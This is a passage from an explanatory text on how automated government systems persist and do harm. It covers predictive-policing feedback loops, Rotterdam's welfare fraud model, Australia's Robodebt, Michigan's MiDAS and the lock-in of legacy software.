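In the urn model, the record of crime changes but the amount of crime doesn't. Predictions can also change what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it was supposed to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make the outcome less likely. A patrol sent to prevent a predicted burglary may scare off the burglar, making a good forecast look wrong.

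To describe this mathematically, let θ be the settings of a model and D(θ) the population of cases that results when an agency uses that model. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the size of the model's error on a case Z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the population stays the same whichever model the agency uses. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption and define a model θₛ as performatively stable if

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ).

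If the agency uses the model θₛ and collects the resulting data, no other settings would fit those data better on average, so retraining on the data gives the same model.

Agencies usually get there, if at all, by retraining repeatedly. Each new model is the one that best fits the data produced under the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model's settings change, γ measures how sharply the error function curves around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly that function's slope can change. For a model that only estimates a single share, using squared error, γ and β are equal. The condition then holds if a change in the model shifts the data by less than the change itself.

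If people react more strongly than that, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app predicts a traffic jam on a road, so drivers avoid it and the road is clear. The next model predicts a clear road, so drivers return and cause a jam. Retraining could alternate between these two forecasts forever.

The two neighbourhoods with equal crime rates are exactly on the boundary. If the department moves ten percentage points of its visits from A to B, ten percentage points of the expected new finds move with them, so ε is 1. Every split of the visits is stable, including 70 to 30, and on average retraining keeps the department at the split it started with.

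A stable model can therefore fit the crime records perfectly while being badly wrong about crime. It can also do harm when its predictions are right. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin, but the same arithmetic applies to two groups of borrowers. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would miss a payment if the bank gave nobody a risk score. Suppose also that scoring pushes each group's rate further in the predicted direction, by 0.3 percentage points for every point between the prediction and 50 per cent.

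The bank first predicts that 60 per cent of the riskier group will miss a payment, and as a result 63 per cent do. It retrains and predicts 63 per cent, and 63.9 per cent miss one. Predictions and outcomes eventually match at about 64.3 per cent. An auditor who compared them would then find nothing wrong, even though about four more borrowers in every hundred in this group miss payments than if the bank had never scored them. The safer group's rate of missed payments falls by the same amount.

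Another model has a slightly lower average squared error than the stable one. A bank that accounted for its own influence and cared only about prediction error would predict that 75 per cent of the riskier group would miss a payment, and 67.5 per cent would then do so. This model exaggerates the risk, but its error is lower because it makes the outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Stable and lowest-error models are similar when people react only weakly to predictions. Neither stability nor low error measures whether borrowers are better off.

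Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records but simulated applicants' responses to their scores. Their convergence proof relies on a well-behaved error function, which neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reworks the framework around how the data respond to a model's predictions rather than to its internal settings.

### The Oakland simulation

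The best-known evidence that police software can create such a loop comes from Oakland, which didn't use the software. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crime there with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Two largely poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the areas outside them, but estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

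They then applied PredPol's published algorithm to the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about the same. There was no feedback at this stage, so the algorithm had only reproduced the pattern in the records.

To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them. They added these invented crimes to the data and ran the algorithm again for the next day. As the simulated year went on, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the targeted places relative to everywhere else.

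The original crime records were therefore real, but the patrols and the extra crimes were simulated. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not involve any actual predictions, and Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that the Oakland police turned the technology down. The simulation assumed that extra patrols lead to extra recorded crime, and it shows what would follow if they do. The New York arrest figures make this assumption plausible for drug offences.

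Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because a health survey measured it independently of the police, and that the feedback result would hold even if their map of drug users was wrong. She is right about the feedback result, but the choice of crime matters more than she allows, because patrols affect how many drug offences the police record much more than they affect how many burglaries the police hear about.

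### The Los Angeles trial

A field trial in Los Angeles tested the software on the kinds of crime it was built to predict. The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, and Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. A random draw determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose that day's boxes, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and made its predictions from reported crimes instead of arrests.

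Black and Latino people made up about the same proportion of arrests on days when the algorithm chose the boxes as on days when it did not. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the locations, for example from 102 to 208 in the Southwest division. But the algorithm's boxes also had far more reported crime, so arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

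These results come from a randomised trial, so they deserve more weight than a simulation, although two of the three authors had helped develop the algorithm. They give some reassurance about a system trained on reported property crime. But the trial could easily have missed a slow feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same streets and worked from the same crime history, so a gradual distortion of that history would have affected both. The doubled arrests also suggest a risk for any department that trains its software on arrests, since all of them would go into the data. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for arrest data or for offences where officers have a lot of discretion.

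Later work suggests the loop is less regular than the urn model implies. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on real crime data from Baltimore, with simulated policing. Racial bias grew in most scenarios, but not constantly, and it sometimes shrank when reported and discovered crime shifted to other neighbourhoods.

A lopsided pattern of inspections can have causes other than a feedback loop. The US Internal Revenue Service doesn't know taxpayers' race, yet Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Their data covered 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. Among people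 claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the gap to a policy decision to prioritize overclaimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. Changing that policy would reduce the gap.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists obtained the model, its code and its training data, some of which the city disclosed by accident. Lighthouse Reports published the investigation with the magazine WIRED in 2023.

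The model used 315 pieces of information about each of roughly 30,000 recipients, including their age, their command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. The city retrained the model each year on past investigations, which numbered 12,707 according to PS News (2023).

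The people in those investigations were not representative of welfare recipients in general. About half of the people in the training data had broken some rule, compared with around 21 per cent in a random sample. A representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880 people under 27, but this one had only 52. Yet age was the most important factor in the score, and being young raised it. The city had collected its cases partly through anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, so the few young people in the data may well have been there because someone already suspected them.

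Braun and colleagues tested the real model on altered copies of the records. When they changed the records to describe each person as a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they described each person as a single Dutch man. This shows how the model treated those characteristics, but the people it scored were partly hypothetical.

Nobody has measured a feedback loop in Rotterdam. The journalists never received the labels that recorded who had broken the rules, so they could not check whether the model was accurate for any group or whether retraining made it less accurate.

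Runaway suspicion is also less likely with Rotterdam's data than in the urn model, because the city recorded investigations that found nothing as "no fraud". In the urn model, a visit that finds no crime adds nothing to the data. If Rotterdam's model wrongly suspected young people, hundreds of investigations of honest young people should have lowered their scores at the next retraining. The opposite error would be harder to correct. The model rarely led the city to investigate people with low scores, so the city had few chances to learn that those scores were too low.

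This correction works only if investigators look equally hard at everyone. Some of Rotterdam's checks covered only documents, while in others investigators visited homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes. Recipients had to report any change in their finances or living situation, so a determined investigator could probably find an unreported change in quite a few households.

The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a problem in 21 of 100 cases, that suggests the model would find one in about 32, so most of the people it flagged had probably done nothing wrong.

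### What random inspections can and cannot fix

An agency can break the loop of selective observation by choosing some of its inspections at random. In the example with two equally law-abiding neighbourhoods, 1,000 visits split evenly would find about 50 crimes in each, which would be very unlikely if crime rates differed as much as the 70 to 30 record suggests. The department would need far more visits to detect a small difference, about 15,000 for one between 10 and 11 per cent to stand out clearly from chance.

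Random checks find less wrongdoing than well-targeted ones, and most of the people they trouble are innocent. In Rotterdam, about 79 out of 100 would be. But without its random sample, the city could not have known that the proportion of rule-breakers in its training data was more than double the true rate. The Internal Revenue Service also carries out random audits, and *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used those from 2010 to 2014 to study how different ways of selecting taxpayers would shift the audit burden between income groups.

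Random inspections cannot correct for predictions that change people's behaviour. A bank that examines a random sample of its borrowers will find that those paying high interest do miss more payments. To learn whether the interest rate is the cause, it would have to offer a lower rate to some high-risk borrowers chosen at random and see how many paid on time.

### A loop without money or authority

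A prediction that produces its own evidence can give an administration reasons to act, such as new suspects and new places to patrol. It can also make the software look justified, since the police do find crime where it sends them. But a longer record of crime doesn't pay for the patrols or renew the software licence, and it gives nobody the legal power to stop a benefit. An agency can cite the record when it asks a city council for money, but the council still has to agree.

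Several customers abandoned this kind of software while it was still producing predictions. Motherboard reports that police in Milpitas, California, cut ties with PredPol in 2014 and that nearby Richmond later cancelled its contract. Departments in the area doubted that knowing where a crime might happen would help them prevent it. Rotterdam suspended its model, which produced a list of suspects every year, in 2021 after outside auditors warned that some of its data could bias the results and that residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them.

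## Budgets, penalties and contracts that keep a system running

A wrongly calculated debt may bring in money, whereas a growing record of crime does not by itself. If a benefits agency demands $5,000 from a woman who owes nothing and she pays, the state can spend that money like any other revenue. A finance ministry can also budget for such payments before they arrive. Contractors who collect the debts or maintain the software may gain as well.

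The best-documented cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ministers adopted to save money, and Michigan's MiDAS system, whose fraud penalties went into a special state account.

### Savings booked in advance

Suppose a welfare department tells the cabinet that a new computer check will cost $100 million and recover $500 million in overpaid benefits over four years. Before any money has been recovered, the finance ministry enters a net saving of $400 million in its forecasts, and the government plans its other spending accordingly. The department also gets $100 million to run the check, which its officials would welcome if, as Niskanen assumed, they want the largest possible budget.

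A year later, an official finds that many of the debts are wrong. Dropping the check before the budget would have left no gap to fill, but now the government would have to find another saving or admit to a larger deficit. The minister who proposed the check therefore has a reason to hope the official is mistaken. The forecast creates this pressure whether or not the money arrives.

The forecast may also contain the same error as the check. If officials estimate savings by multiplying the number of suspicious cases by the average debt, a method that produces false debts will have higher forecast savings than an accurate one, and so look like the better investment.

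### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on benefits had to report what they earned each fortnight, because the law tied each payment to that fortnight's income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, describes how the scheme checked these reports. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, took a person's yearly income from the tax office and divided it by 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight on benefit, the department asked them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded money back.

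Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit and correctly reports no earnings. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have left A$13,000 unreported while on benefit.

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would entitle her to only A$50, so the program counts A$450 of each payment as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, although every payment was correct. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this doesn't reduce the debt, because she claimed nothing in those fortnights.

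Averaging income is reliable for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Casual workers and people between jobs are more likely to need benefits for only part of a year, so the method worked worst on the kind of people the department was checking.

The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. The department could have asked employers for the missing details, but that would have taken staff time, so much of the expected saving depended on making recipients do the checking.

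### The legal advice that Cabinet did not see

In 2014, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. Human Services still put the proposal to the minister, Scott Morrison, on 12 February 2015, and he authorised further work. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the plan on 25 March as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The document before the committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

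That May, the budget papers forecast that the whole package of welfare compliance measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years. An opinion piece in Independent Australia, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, puts the saving credited to Robodebt at A$1 billion. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015, and the government expanded it in later budgets, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

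By the end of 2016, newspapers were carrying many accounts from people who said they owed nothing. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry. Social Services gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice along with new advice in the scheme's favour, and said the earlier advice had concerned a different proposal. The royal commission later found that this explanation was false, that the new advice was wrong, and that pressure on the lawyer who wrote it had influenced its conclusion.

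In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the scheme resumed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions went against averaging in individual cases. The department kept using it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the department that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. That November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging.

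### What Robodebt raised and what it cost

Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, counts A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

A class action led to a first settlement in 2020, which The New Daily values at A$1.2 billion and iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* at A$1.8 billion. Both totals consist mostly of refunds and cancellations of debts that people should never have had to pay. The new money was A$112 million for interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

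The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the royal commission uncovered how officials had misled earlier investigations. In September 2025, Attorney-General Rowland announced that the government would pay a further A$475 million in compensation (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). The Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, legal costs of A$13.5 million and up to A$60 million for administration are additional, and individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028.

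About 125,000 people will share the compensation, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). This cost exceeds the savings forecast for the entire 2015 package. The judge, Jonathan Beach, thanked two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices, and criticised officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

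### Findings against officials

The royal commission, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" and says she was startled by the many other ways in which the scheme failed the public interest. She attributed the scheme's survival to particular people who had kept averaging out of the Cabinet papers, given the Ombudsman a false account and failed to act on warnings that it was unlawful. In a sealed chapter, she referred six of them, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

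The commission at first declined to investigate, reasoning that a second investigation was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals and decided that an investigation was in the public interest.

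In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution, because important admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal court.

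The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as clearing him of the allegation that he had misled Cabinet. But the NACC's task was narrower than Holmes's. It had to decide whether each person's conduct met a legal definition of corruption, and an official can be careless or slow to ask questions without meeting that definition.

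### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money and under criticism when it ordered the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went into service in October 2013. The state owed the federal government $3.8 billion for unemployment benefits in 2010. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, adds that the state's auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, and that the agency had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

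MiDAS searched for discrepancies between claimants' records and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to anyone it flagged. If the claimant did not reply, or chose certain answers, the program recorded fraud. It could then stop benefits and start taking money from wages and tax refunds without any official looking at the case. Michigan Public (2017) reports that MiDAS also searched six years back, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped claiming and had little reason to expect them.

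One of MiDAS's errors closely resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 early in a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those spent on benefits.

The penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment, according to Midpage (2019), a legal research service. A claimant who had supposedly been overpaid $3,000 would owe $15,000 in repayment and penalty, plus interest. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014 and took his tax refund the following June, even though he had objected on time. In September 2015 the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money.

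The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It then reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged as fraud and found no fraud in 20,965 (93 per cent), according to the Michigan Building Trades Council (2017). The agency's later, larger review produced a lower figure, though people often quote 93 per cent as the error rate of the whole system.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of those in which an investigator had also been involved. MIRS News Service puts the total at 43,928 reversals. In most of them, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive anyone, and so owed some money but not the fourfold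 penalty.

### Where Michigan's penalties went

When Michigan recovered money from a claimant, the overpaid benefits went back to the trust fund that pays unemployment benefits. The Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group, explains that the penalties and interest went into a separate account. So when the state recovered the full amount from someone accused of fraud, $4 of every $5, excluding interest, went into that account.

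The state law in Justia's *2010 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2010) made money in the account continuously available for running the unemployment agency. On paper, then, the agency had a direct incentive to accuse people of fraud, because it could pay its staff with the penalties it collected.

Gielczyk (2019), in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, published the account's figures for the state legislature, in millions of dollars:

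| Year to September | Revenue | Spending | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2013 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2014 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2015 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2016 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2017 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 159.9 |
| 2018 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 160.1 |

The balance grew about fiftyfold in seven years. But revenue was already rising before MiDAS, and it included penalties on employers who had not paid their contributions. Gielczyk says the share from wrongly accused people is unknown.

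The refunds suggest that this share was fairly small. After the full review, the agency set out to return $20.8 million, some of it from the trust fund. That was about 15 per cent of the account's $138 million revenue over the three years to September 2016. In an earlier batch of reversed cases, the agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), and in many of the others it had never collected the penalty. Democrats in the state legislature complained that the agency hadn't explained how it calculated the $20.8 million, so the true share may be higher.

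The agency also used very little of the money. In the year to September 2017, lawmakers allowed it to spend $22.7 million from the account on administration, but it spent $1.2 million because federal funds covered most of its costs. Other parts of the state government benefited more. A 2015 law opened the account to workforce training, which soon received $25.9 million a year from it. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that lawmakers also took $10 million to help balance the state budget.

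### The lawsuits over MiDAS

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing. About 3,000 of them won a $20 million settlement in January 2024.

A federal case against individual officials and contractors was less successful. In 2019 an appeals court let the claimants proceed with their claim that the officials had denied them a fair procedure. In 2023 the same court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

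MiDAS kept running without its automatic fraud findings. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) was still designing a replacement for MiDAS.

### What suppliers gain

Private companies helped to build MiDAS, and a company may want a system to continue even if the government that bought it doesn't. The strength of this incentive depends on the company's contract. A supplier paid a fixed price for delivering software gains nothing from additional fraud findings, while one paid a fee per case gains from every case, including the false ones. A supplier hoping for renewal mainly needs to keep its customer, and the cost of replacing old software discourages the customer from leaving.

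Paying contractors by commission creates the most obvious problem. Suppose a contractor keeps 10 per cent of each $5,000 debt it collects, and one debt in three is false. If it checks nothing, it earns $500 a case. If it spends $100 checking each case and drops the false ones, it earns an average of $233. Even if every false debt were discovered and the government made the contractor return the fee, it would still earn an average of $333 a case by checking nothing. Checking would become worthwhile only if the contractor also had to pay a fine of more than $300 for each false debt.

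American governments have dealt with this problem in different ways. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays some of its auditors a share of the improper payments they recover, and they must return the fee if they lose on appeal. California bars cities from paying red-light camera suppliers based on the number of tickets.

A failing system can create work for suppliers too. Human Services hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help with Robodebt's operating problems, and Michigan hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS. These contracts gave the firms a reason to be tactful about the customer's existing system, but probably little reason to keep it running.

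### Did the money keep these systems going?

Robodebt was self-perpetuating if the expectation of savings helped keep it going whether or not it served people well. The government adopted the scheme as a budget measure and expanded it in later budgets, so it would probably have closed the scheme without that expectation. An accurate version would have saved less, because it would have needed more staff and found fewer debts. The scheme ran for four years even though people with false debts got nothing they valued from it.

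So Robodebt probably qualifies, at least if we count benefit recipients as the people it served. The case is less clear if we count taxpayers, because recovering genuine overpayments does serve them, and ministers could believe that Robodebt was doing so. But those ministers were relying on a forecast, and taxpayers ended up losing a great deal of money. The scheme continued partly because it appeared to benefit them.

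MiDAS is weaker evidence that penalties keep a system running than the growth of the penalty account suggests. In the two financial years that covered nearly all the automatic findings, the state spent only about $1.1 million a year from the account. The agency would probably have kept the automatic findings even if the penalties had brought in nothing, because the findings saved staff time and addressed the auditor's complaint about missed fraud.

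Lawmakers came to rely on the penalties mostly after the automatic findings had stopped. Even then, they passed laws in 2017 that greatly reduced the penalties and sent part of the money elsewhere. The state also had a financial reason to reopen old cases. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reports that it risked losing $100 million in federal money if it did not, far more than its unemployment agency ever drew from the penalties.

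In both Australia and Michigan, the money could support the system only through people's actions. Cabinet approved the Australian forecast, managers defended it, and budget rules made it awkward to withdraw. Michigan's legislature decided who could spend the money from penalties.

### Whether the figures left officials any choice

Someone could object that these people weren't really in control, because they were responding to figures the system had generated. Averaging made undeclared income look widespread, which made the savings look large. Cabinet saw the promised savings but not the method behind them. After that, any official who questioned the method was also questioning the budget. In Michigan, tens of thousands of fraud findings seemed to confirm that the agency had been missing fraud, but even in cases that investigators had looked at, the agency later reversed 44 per cent of the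 findings.

In The Westminster Tradition's podcast interview *Kylie Kilgour, Deputy Commissioner at the NACC*, Kilgour, who led the anti-corruption investigation, discusses four contributing factors: ignorance of the law, failure to work with lawyers, rushed timelines and pressure from senior people. Officials working under these conditions might well accept a convenient number without asking where it came from.

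But the findings mostly support the view that people kept Robodebt going. People inside the government knew about its legal problem before Cabinet approved any savings, so the forecast can't explain why the 2015 proposal left the problem out. Two officials intentionally misled others about the scheme, which would hardly have been necessary if the figures had been enough to sustain it. Their colleagues could also have acted differently, since the department paused the scheme in January 2017 despite the savings in the budget and could have kept it paused until it had an honest answer about the law.

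Michigan's managers had a similar choice. They turned off the automatic findings in August 2015, while penalty revenue was still rising, and the account had its best year afterward.

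## Old software that law and policy must fit

A legacy system is old software that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change. An operator is locked in when leaving a system would cost more than keeping it, even if a better one exists. Switching off one function is usually much easier than replacing the software an office needs to pay people every week, as Michigan found with MiDAS.

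### How an office becomes unable to leave its software

Suppose a benefits agency installs a payments program in 1985. In 1993 a programmer adds an exception for people with two employers and doesn't document it. She retires in 2005. When the agency later wants to change its rules on earnings, nobody knows whether the exception is still needed or what else relies on it, so the safest course is to leave it and write another exception around it. After thirty years there are hundreds of such exceptions, and the code has become the only complete statement of how the agency calculates a benefit.

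By then other organisations depend on the program too. The tax authority copies its figures every night, a housing office uses them to set rents, and the bank expects a payment file in a particular format. To replace the program, the agency must either persuade all of them to change on the same day or build temporary links between the old program and the new one.

The agency also loses the ability to work without software. If it makes 50,000 payments a week and a clerk needs 20 minutes to calculate each one by hand, it would need about 480 trained clerks to replace the software, and by now it has few or none.

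Some organisations can still work manually when their computers fail. When criminals encrypted much of the Irish health service's computer network in May 2021, hospitals went back to pen and paper. They had to cancel many appointments, and full recovery took about four months, but they still had their doctors and nurses. An agency that had automated its assessments would have no equivalent staff.

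Old software becomes harder to replace partly because it is used. Each year of use adds exceptions and links to other systems, and more of the people who knew the old procedures leave. The growing difficulty of replacing the software helps keep it in place, whether or not claimants are getting what they need, so lock-in can pass the test for self-perpetuation. But it perpetuates the software rather than the agency, because a parliament could abolish the benefit without having to replace the software that pays it.

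### Why an operator might keep a harmful system

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how an operator could sensibly keep a system that does a lot of damage. The operator keeps the old system as long as

old running cost + operator's share of the harm < new running cost + yearly cost of replacement and its risk.

Suppose the old system costs $20 million a year to run and does $30 million of harm to the public each year, for example by wrongly stopping benefits. The operator bears only 5 per cent of that harm, through complaints and refunds. A new system would do no harm and cost $10 million a year to run, but the replacement would cost another $13 million a year, spread over the system's life and including an allowance for the risk of failure.

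The operator keeps the old system because its total is 20 + 1.5 = 21.5, compared with 10 + 13 = 23 for the new one. When all the harm is counted, the totals are 50 for the old system and 23 for the new one, so the public would be far better off with the new system. The operator would switch only if it bore more than 10 per cent of the harm.

The operator might also have staff take over the harmful function, which would be cheaper than replacing everything. If this cost another $4 million a year and cut the harm from $30 million to $5 million, the total cost would fall from $50 million to $29 million. But the operator's own cost would rise from $21.5 million to $24.25 million, so it would still have no financial reason to act.

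The model assumes that the operator knows about the harm and compares costs over many years. Real managers may know less, and most of the cost of a replacement often comes at the start, while the savings come after the manager who requested it has moved on. The model also leaves out duty, though officials sometimes pay for fixes because they feel obliged to.

### How much old software governments run

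The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and cybersecurity. Agencies have typically reported spending about 80 per cent of this on operating and maintaining existing systems, according to *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. That leaves only about a fifth for building or buying anything else, though the 80 per cent doesn't measure lock-in, because new systems need maintenance too.

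In 2019 GAO named the ten federal legacy systems most in need of modernisation. By February 2025 agencies had finished three. FedScoop reports that the other seven were between 23 and 59 years old and cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to operate. In 2025 GAO identified 11 of the most critical systems and found that agencies hadn't fully documented their plans for eight of them. GAO auditor Kevin Walsh said in a 2025 GAO podcast that the government had put off the problem.

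Delaying a replacement can be reasonable, though, since officials may have seen an earlier one fail. GAO also examined 16 critical IT projects, most meant to replace or modernise legacy systems, and found that many were at high risk of security threats, technical trouble or overspending.

In Britain, the National Audit Office reported in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and that the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack. The number is a poor guide to cost, since a small database and a national payments system each count as one.

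### Three cases in which software is said to have shaped policy

In March 2020 the US Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit. Many lawmakers had wanted to replace each worker's lost wages, but the Labor Department warned that the states' computer systems, some of them decades old, couldn't quickly calculate that amount for each person. The flat $600 was roughly the gap between the average weekly wage and the average benefit. In April, New Jersey's governor asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

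Because the supplement was a flat $600 a week, few people received exactly what they had lost in wages. Someone who had earned $500 a week and qualified for $250 received $850, while someone who had earned $1,500 and qualified for $500 received $1,100. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could get more in benefits than they had lost in wages.

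Software is very probably the reason this payment was a flat sum, but Congress still chose the amount, since $400 would have been just as easy to program. Some senators proposed capping benefits at a worker's former wage, but their amendment failed on a tied vote. When Congress revived the supplement in December 2020, it again chose a flat sum, $300, although the states had been given nine months to prepare for something better.

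The claim in the British case is stronger, but the evidence for it is weaker. In April 2022 most benefits rose by 3.1 per cent while inflation was 7 per cent. The Independent's *‘Computer says no’* reports that the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, told Bloomberg News the next month that many of the systems could raise payments only once a year. *Ageing DWP IT 'stopped Sunak raising benefits to keep pace with inflation'* (Trendall, 2022) notes that officials had reportedly advised him of this limit. UKAuthority, citing The Times, traces the problem to jobseeker's allowance and employment and support allowance, which ran on systems dating from the 1980s.

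The limit did exist for some benefits. Tetlow explains in *IT constraints can shape policy design*, written for the think tank Institute for Government, that changing these older benefits took a few months' notice, and that the state pension was difficult to adjust more than once a year. Universal Credit, the newer benefit then supporting about 5.6 million people, ran on a modern system that could change its rates very quickly. This helps explain why the government gave Universal Credit claimants an extra £20 a week when the pandemic began but gave people on the older benefits no similar rise, so that people in much the same need got different amounts.

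But the software didn't force Sunak's decision in 2022. The architect of Universal Credit told the New Statesman that IT problems would not stop the government raising benefits. Tetlow notes that Sunak could have ordered a rise and accepted some delay, as he did with a tax cut that payroll software couldn't apply until July. Later in May he announced a flat payment of £650, in two instalments, for households on means-tested benefits, which got round the old software as the American $600 had.

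Germany's A2LL software is a better example of staff adapting to a program than of lawmakers doing so. From January 2005, job centres used it to calculate a new unemployment benefit. It padded short bank account numbers with zeros at the wrong end, so many of the first payments failed. When the program couldn't handle a case, caseworkers relied on workarounds to pay people what the law set out. The federal employment agency began replacing it only in 2014.

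### An Australian law changed and the software didn't

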